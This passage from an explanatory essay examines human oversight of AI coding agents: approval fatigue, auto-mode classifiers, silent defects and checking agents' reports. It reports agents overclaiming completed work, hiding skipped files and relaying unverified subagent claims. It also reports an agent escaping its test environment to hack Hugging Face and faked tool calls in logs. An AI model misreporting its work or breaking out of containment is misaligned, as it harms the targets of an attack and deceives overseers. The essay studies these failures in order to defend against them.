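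Anthropic attributes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions to a change in how experienced users supervise. Instead of approving each step, they watch the work, ready to interrupt. The alternative explanation is overtrust, in which people give up a check they still need and the extra interruptions don't make up for it.

The interruption rate can't measure vigilance by itself, because a user who switches to automatic approval no longer has prompts to refuse. If a turn under manual approval includes four prompts and the user refuses 3 per cent of them, she refuses at least one in about 11 per cent of turns (1 − 0.97⁴). A rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns would replace fewer than half of those refusals. The four prompts are an assumption, and the 3 per cent comes from a later period.

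People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent did so when it was about to run a risky command. A developer who actively monitors the direction of the work can therefore still overlook a dangerous step.

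The survey contains evidence for both readings. Fifty-seven per cent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action, so the lighter review doesn't seem to be limited to low-risk work, where it would be reasonable.

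Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring how well people oversee agents by planting known errors, timing reviews and recording how often people overrule the agent. Together with the timing of interruptions, these measurements could help separate the two readings:

| What to measure | If users monitor actively | If users overtrust the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Experienced users catch at least as many as new users | Experienced users catch fewer |
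| Timing of interruptions | Often before a harmful step | Mostly after the harm, or for other reasons |
| Time spent reviewing | Longer when the stakes are higher | Much the same whatever the stakes |
| Rate of overruling the agent | Falls where the agent has improved | Falls whether it has improved or not |

Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, because Anthropic's figures compare users with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic notes that they may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can lose its value once employers judge people by it.

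Active monitoring also requires someone to be present. The typical turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds, so most of these users were probably never away for long.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that people get bored with prompts. One reason is Bainbridge's irony, that an agent takes over the work that keeps its overseer skilled. They add that an agent produces more than anyone can read, and that approving one fluent explanation after another encourages quick decisions. People then find it hard to switch to slow, careful thought when something unusual appears.

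Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer even less reason to check. They present this as a possible failure and don't claim to have observed the whole loop in a working product.

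One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects on people are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. But their direct evidence of lasting harm is thin, and consists largely of self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

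Others believe that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose, among other things, letting the agent finish a unit of work and present all the changes together. But they also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI, because explanations can be wrong and reading them takes the same attention that long sessions use up. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Better information in the prompts they tested substantially reduced unsafe approvals, but about a quarter of the unsafe requests were still approved.

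The remaining objection is that overseers will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on people's preferences can't be the whole solution if those preferences come from overseers who have stopped checking. The second point holds only if developers don't check these overseers' approvals against something else, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing.

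Anthropic's experiment supports only part of the argument. It suggests that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate within a session, which a night's sleep might reverse. Testing the more serious claim, that months of supervising agents leave people less able to supervise them, would require measuring the same developers' skills before and after. The Polish colonoscopy study is closer to this design, although it concerned a different kind of AI system.

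### When more questions make a reviewer less safe

If every prompt uses up some of a reviewer's attention, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan judged 83 of them risky enough to need approval or a block. A program, here called the guard, gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a reviewer and lets the rest run. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

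*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

A reviewer with capacity *C* catches everything in the first *C* reviews. The chance of catching a problem then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20 per cent after 40 more.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
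|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simple inequality, which follows from the formula, shows why. Suppose the guard sends one more action to a reviewer who is already tiring, and *q* is the chance that the action is dangerous. The reviewer catches it with probability *r*, which adds *q* × *r* to the expected number of catches. But the extra review also lowers the reviewer's chance of catching each of the *D* dangerous actions still to come by 0.02. Sending the action is therefore worthwhile only if

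*q* × *r* > 0.02 × *D*.

If *r* is 0.8 and ten dangerous actions are still to come, *q* has to be above 25 per cent. Asking the reviewer about a command that is almost certainly harmless makes them more likely to miss a dangerous one.

Turan states that this is a simulation and that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The percentages also don't describe ordinary work, because two-thirds of the actions were risky. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never falls below 20 per cent, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17 per cent and fell to about 5. The model also doesn't include rest for the reviewer. The risk labels are debatable too, because three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

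Yan's experiment suggests that asking less often isn't enough. One group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent among people who had to approve everything. Fatigue can't explain this, because the group with fewer prompts was less careful. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the group that set rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment.

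### Trusting a second machine

Auto mode removes most of these prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. Most other actions, such as shell commands and downloads, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

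In Anthropic's tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about one blocked action in six would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only blocked actions would have far more reason to pay attention than someone who reviewed everything. Auto mode doesn't normally send blocked actions to a person first. The agent gets the refusal and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running without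 a screen on which to ask, Claude Code ends the process, which is a simple fallback for when no one is there to oversee the agent.

The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing a prompt. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The wording of the original instruction therefore matters more than it did when the developer could refuse each command. In Sheridan's terms, auto mode shifts some of the developer's work from monitoring back to teaching.

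The developer now has to trust the classifier as well as the agent, and she can overtrust it for all the same reasons. If it seems to work for 200 nights, she'll probably stop wondering what it allowed. She will also get less practice at recognising dangerous commands. If she does check the commands, she may struggle most with the ones the classifier got wrong, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment suggests they will do this badly if those changes arrive among dozens of routine prompts.

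Future usage figures will also be harder to interpret. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A developer who lets the agent run without approving its actions may therefore trust it completely, or may never have opened the settings.

Automated approval also checks only whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, while an owner also cares whether the work is correct. The billing agent could make every invoice round the wrong way by editing a file inside the project. Auto mode allows such edits without consulting the classifier because, according to Anthropic, developers can review them later. Anthropic reports that the robotics company Nuro already runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has its engineers review the finished changes in the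 morning. That review may be the first time a person looks at the work.

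## Checking an AI agent's work after an absence

A developer who reviews an agent's overnight work has the changed files, a log of the agent's actions and a report, usually written by the agent. If she had been watching, she would also know which approaches the agent tried and dropped, and she could have stopped a mistake at the fifth step. By morning, hundreds of later steps may depend on that mistake. She also has to decide how far to trust the report, which she would hardly need to do if she had seen the work happen.

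Few people go back through everything an agent did overnight. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. Silent defects pass automatic tests by definition, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review and assumed it was correct if it passed those tests.

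### Silent defects in code that looked finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch defects in AI-written code that passes the required checks. Thirty-six people with at least basic skill in Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect but passed the checks in two, and visibly failed the checks in the other two, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The experimenters had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

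Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39 per cent. That is almost exactly the 0.4 assumed for a weak check in the earlier example of how often to look. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of this gap is probably the time it took to fix the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped them resolve the other defects. But they also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the others), which is consistent with reading and thinking.

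Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an organisation that chooses reviewers by how much they use agents may not get people who are better at checking the agents' work.

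The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, and nine of 12 people resolved the problem. In a timetable task, the code merged two classes when one began just as the other ended, and only one of 12 people resolved it. The overall rate of 39 per cent is an average over six defects, so it depends on which ones the researchers chose.

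Most participants did check, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect:

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop was between the first and second rows of the table. In 23 tasks, participants only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In the billing task, rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but did not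 understand it, as also happened in the life-support experiment.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

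A temporary rise in alertness after the visible failure would not fully explain the drop to nine per cent, which is another reason for caution. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so their success rate should have returned to about that level once the effect wore off. Chance or differences between the six people and the rest may account for much of the drop.

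The experiment tested review but not absence, because participants sat at the computer throughout. They had read the requirements minutes earlier and had one function to check. Four of their six tasks contained a defect, which is probably a far higher rate than a developer expects from an agent she has used for months. These conditions should have made the defects easier to find than they would be after a night away. But the tasks had no real consequences, and one participant said they felt low-stakes, so there was no need to put in as much effort.

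### More work for each reviewer

Agents also increase the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

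Developers roughly reached the target after ten months, and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
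| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

People still approved about half of the pull requests without a comment. Because there were many more pull requests, the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without a comment each month but commented on no more than before.

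Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. The organisation seems to have run short of reviewers' time, which it made up for with automated reviews.

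This didn't cause any obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But developers reverse a change only once they notice something wrong with it, so these measures miss defects that nobody has found. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools.

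Human review is often missing from open-source projects too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests that a person and an AI had written together had no review or comment from anyone else. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers commented less per line. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

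### What an agent's own report is worth

When people cannot read all the work, they rely more on the agent's account of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 per cent).

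They also analysed 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. These claims often described real work. One agent merged the right changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check applied to the previous version.

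On average, correcting such a claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, though half the cases took under six minutes. These figures exclude the time users spent thinking and cover only claims that somebody questioned. An overseer who accepts a false claim spends no time correcting it until it causes a problem.

Reports can also mislead by what they omit. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 AI models to review sets of files with planted defects and explain how they had scoped the review. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to that file.

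| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of the runs, and they hid or denied the gap in 80 per cent of those incomplete runs. A claim of a full review was therefore weak evidence that the agent had done one. Even if every agent that opened all the files had said so, only 366 of 775 such claims (47 per cent) would have been true.

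Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they used only five scenarios, so their rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Yang and colleagues' lower figure comes from ordinary sessions, so it is a better guide to what developers will encounter, though it counts any report with an unfaithful claim, even a trivial one.

An agent's report is more believable when it admits failure or partial completion than when it claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the task was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. With only 21 such admissions, their true error rate could be as high as 13 per cent. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for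 appearing to finish, which could explain the difference, since an agent would then have little reason to invent a failure.

### How long an error can go unnoticed

If the billing agent makes a mistake at one in the morning and the developer finds it at eight, the detection lag is seven hours. If she misses it then, the lag may be far longer, because the next morning she reviews the new changes and has no reason to reopen the old ones. The earlier formula for how often to check doesn't fit this case, because the first review of finished work may be the only one before a customer complains.

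Suppose she catches 40 per cent of such errors at eight, and customers report the others after 30 days. The average lag is

0.4 × 7 hours + 0.6 × 30 days ≈ 18 days.

Getting up at four instead would shorten the average by 1.6 hours, while raising her detection rate from 40 to 50 per cent would shorten it by about three days. The numbers are invented, but whenever missed errors stay hidden for weeks, a better review helps much more than an earlier one.

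In July 2026, a victim noticed before the overseer did. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story based partly on unnamed sources, give this sequence:

- Around 9 July, an agent first tried to leave its test environment.
- The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.
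- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Only after that did OpenAI realise that its own agent was responsible.
- Around 20 July, the two companies discussed the matter for the first time.

That conversation took place nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. A spokeswoman for OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. Sending a message between the two companies took almost no time, so the whole delay came from people not knowing there was anything to discuss.

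One incident can't show how long such lags usually are. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others that organisations record how long they take to discover defects, grouped by severity. Such a record would also show who found each defect. If customers or strangers keep finding an agent's errors before its owner does, her review isn't working, however many changes she approves.

### Checking the report against the log

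One remedy is to compare the agent's claims with the log of its actions. People don't seem to be good at this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read a detailed display of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but they also felt more confident without being meaningfully more accurate, which could make overtrust worse.

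Software does better. Yang and colleagues built a detector that searches the log for support for each claim in a report. They compared it with simply asking the same AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims.

| | Simple request | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found | 60% | 87% |
| Alarms that were correct | 79% | 91% |

Because the model was the same, the improvement came from telling it what kinds of error to look for and making it go through the claims. The Python programmers who asked their agent to "check" the code had made a similarly vague request. However, Yang and colleagues created both the detector's categories and the labels they tested it against, so it may do less well by other people's standards.

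A person can check some of an agent's claims against its log without using an AI model. Smyth and colleagues' program used only the log to determine which files had entered an agent's working context. Anyone could use a similar program to check an agent's claim that it had reviewed all the files.

The log of the agent's work has to be trustworthy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. The software around the agent should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't change it.

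Even a perfect comparison of an agent's report with its actions only establishes that the report is true. An agent that has misread a rounding rule can describe its work accurately and still get every invoice wrong.

### Planted errors

Planting known errors among an agent's changes tests the reviewer on the work itself. It also provides an estimate of how much she misses. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors over several weeks, and the developer finds eight of them and four real ones. If she finds real errors at the same rate as planted ones, there were about

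4 / (8/20) = 10

real errors, and six are still in the code.

The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 61 per cent. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones, and Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks show how easy it is to get this wrong. Someone who planted only errors like the refund problem would expect the developer to find three-quarters of them, and would badly underestimate how many errors like the timetable problem remained. Smyth and colleagues checked their defects more carefully. Before the experiment, they recorded every line needed to identify each defect, confirmed that an AI model could find it when given only the relevant files, and confirmed that the model did not report it after they removed it.

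Planted errors may also improve reviewers' checking if they learn which ones they missed. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. More of their checks addressed a real risk, and they understood the evidence better, though they did not check more often. One participant who had felt sure of all three solutions learned that one was wrong, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on.

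Practice with the tasks could explain some of this gain, since no group worked without feedback. But the gain is consistent with the older experiments on training people with failures. Participants' confidence stayed almost the same (4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second), so a manager couldn't have detected the improvement by asking participants how sure they were.

Organisations can also test their oversight beyond code review. Bodkin and colleagues describe another proposal by Chan and others, in which an AI system is told to sabotage an organisation's research and the organisation checks whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. They point out that this test, as described, mainly covers automated monitoring, and that people could understand very little of the work even if the monitoring passed.

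### Independent reviewers

A second reviewer helps only if that reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Working in pairs didn't help the flight crews described earlier, and a developer who knows a program has already reviewed a change may check it less carefully. Agents that check other agents' work can pass on their claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues found that agents opened more files when they had to delegate parts of a review to other agents, but most of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

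An independent reviewer should therefore start from the company's written requirements and the finished work, and read the agent's report only afterwards. For the billing program, a colleague from accounts might calculate ten invoices by hand, including one with a refund. The colleague doesn't need to read any code and won't have seen the agent's interpretation of the rule.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement for AI laboratories, called a comprehension audit. An independent auditor selects a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together, they must understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it. If they don't, they have to stop developing it until they do. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people study their agents' work more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and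 others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The audits would show whether people understand the work, but people who understand a design can still overlook a defect in it.

### Reports that list doubts and irreversible steps

Agents' admissions are more reliable than their claims of success, so it seems sensible to ask for more admissions. An agent's report could list what it didn't check, what it assumed and what it couldn't finish, much as a shift handover lists open problems. The developer could then start with the rounding rule the agent was unsure about and leave the 60 routine edits until later.

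An agent asked to disclose gaps in its work may not do so. Smyth and colleagues' agents were told to explain the scope of their reviews, but when they left a review incomplete, they admitted it in only 20 per cent of runs. OpenAI has reported training a model to admit failure by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding honesty. Its later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews, though they might have done worse without such training. The developer can therefore conclude very little from an empty list of doubts.

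A list of irreversible steps depends less on the agent's honesty, because the software that runs the agent's tools can compile it from the log. The software can list every email the agent sent, every record it deleted and every payment it made, without relying on the agent to judge which ones mattered. None of the studies described here tested such a list. Its main advantage would be to help the developer deal with urgent errors first, since she can fix a badly written function next week but may need to correct a wrong invoice sent overnight before the customer pays it.
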